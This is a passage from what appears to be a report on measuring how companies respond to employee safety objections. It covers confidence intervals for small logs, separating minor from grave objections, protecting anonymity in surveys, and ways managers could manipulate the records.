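Suppose a company logs 20 objections in a year and 6 of them change a decision. The success rate is 6/20 = 30%. With so few cases, the rate could easily have been quite different by chance. A standard way to show this is the Wilson interval:

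(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of objections and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. So the log is consistent with a company that overrules most objections and with one that accepts about half of them.

If the log is complete, the rate for that year is exactly 30%. The interval matters when someone uses that year to judge how the company generally treats objections. It assumes that the 20 cases are independent, which is optimistic if several concerned the same release.

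A small log can't reliably show progress either. If 10 of 20 objections succeeded the following year, the success rate would have risen from 30% to 50%, but a rough 95% interval for the change would run from a 10-point fall to a 50-point rise. With 60 successes out of 200 objections, the interval for the success rate itself would narrow to between 24% and 37%. Few companies are likely to have 200 serious objections in a year, so measuring the rate precisely may take several years of data or a log shared by several companies.

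The average also counts trivial and grave objections alike. The same 20 cases might look like this:

| Objections | Number | Changed a decision | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Grave | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Staff at this company can get a warning label reworded but have not stopped anything dangerous. Five cases are too few to conclude that they never could, since the 95% interval for 0 out of 5 extends to 43%. Still, the 0 out of 5 is the most important fact in the log, and reporting only the 30% would hide it.

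The log omits objections that nobody raised, which is why the design needs the survey. Suppose the survey suggests that employees did not raise another 30 objections and that leadership would have rejected all of them. Staff would then have got their way on only 6 of 50 objections, or 12%. The log could also miss successes, because leadership may have dropped some plans before anyone objected, for fear of how staff would react.

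As with open letters, some of the changes might have happened anyway. If a regulator would have forced two of the six, employees changed the outcome in only four cases, or 20%. Evaluators would need process tracing to find out which changes depended on employees.

### Identification, gaming and candour

Safety teams are often small, so even anonymous figures can expose their members. A company might report that 40 of its 200 employees are afraid to speak, and separately that 37 of the 195 outside one team are. Readers could then subtract to find that three of the five people in that team are afraid. The best protection is for the outside body to keep the raw answers and publish nothing about groups of fewer than, say, ten respondents, including groups that readers could work out by subtraction. It could combine small teams from several companies or pool several surveys. Outsiders would learn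 less about the teams that interest them most, but that is better than exposing someone.

The log is harder to anonymise, because a technical objection may narrow its source to the only two people who understand the test. The public version should therefore contain only totals. Employees could also submit objections through the outside body, which would pass on the argument without the employee's name. This would help most when several people could have made the same argument.

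Companies would have strong reasons to manipulate the numbers. A manager could log many small requests that he was happy to grant, or leave out the serious ones. He could also propose one week of testing when he intended two, then record the second week as a concession to staff. To make this harder, employees should be able to open entries themselves, and an outsider should rate how serious each objection is before anyone knows the outcome. Evaluators could also compare the manager's stated plan with earlier drafts and messages.

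The survey would provide another check. If 40 respondents say they raised a serious objection and only 15 of them say it went into the log, the log is missing more than 60% of those cases. A determined company could still cheat, but more people would have to keep quiet about it. Not setting a target for the success rate would also help, because some objections are wrong and a company that accepted all of them would be making bad decisions.

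The most serious objection is that a log could damage the debate it is meant to measure. A researcher may speak freely in a meeting but hesitate to record a half-formed doubt in a log that lawyers could later demand. Executives may stop writing down their plans for the same reason. Homewood and colleagues also list self-censorship by employees as a risk of outside reviews.

If the log covered only formal objections to major decisions, everyday arguments would not be recorded. An employee could first discuss a doubt with colleagues and make an entry only if she still disagreed once leadership had a plan. The company could also introduce the log in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare how willing people in each half were to speak up, before and after. If willingness fell in the teams with the log, the company should change or abandon it. Executives who moved their discussions off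 the record would be harder to deal with, though evaluators could at least report that a major release had no written plan.
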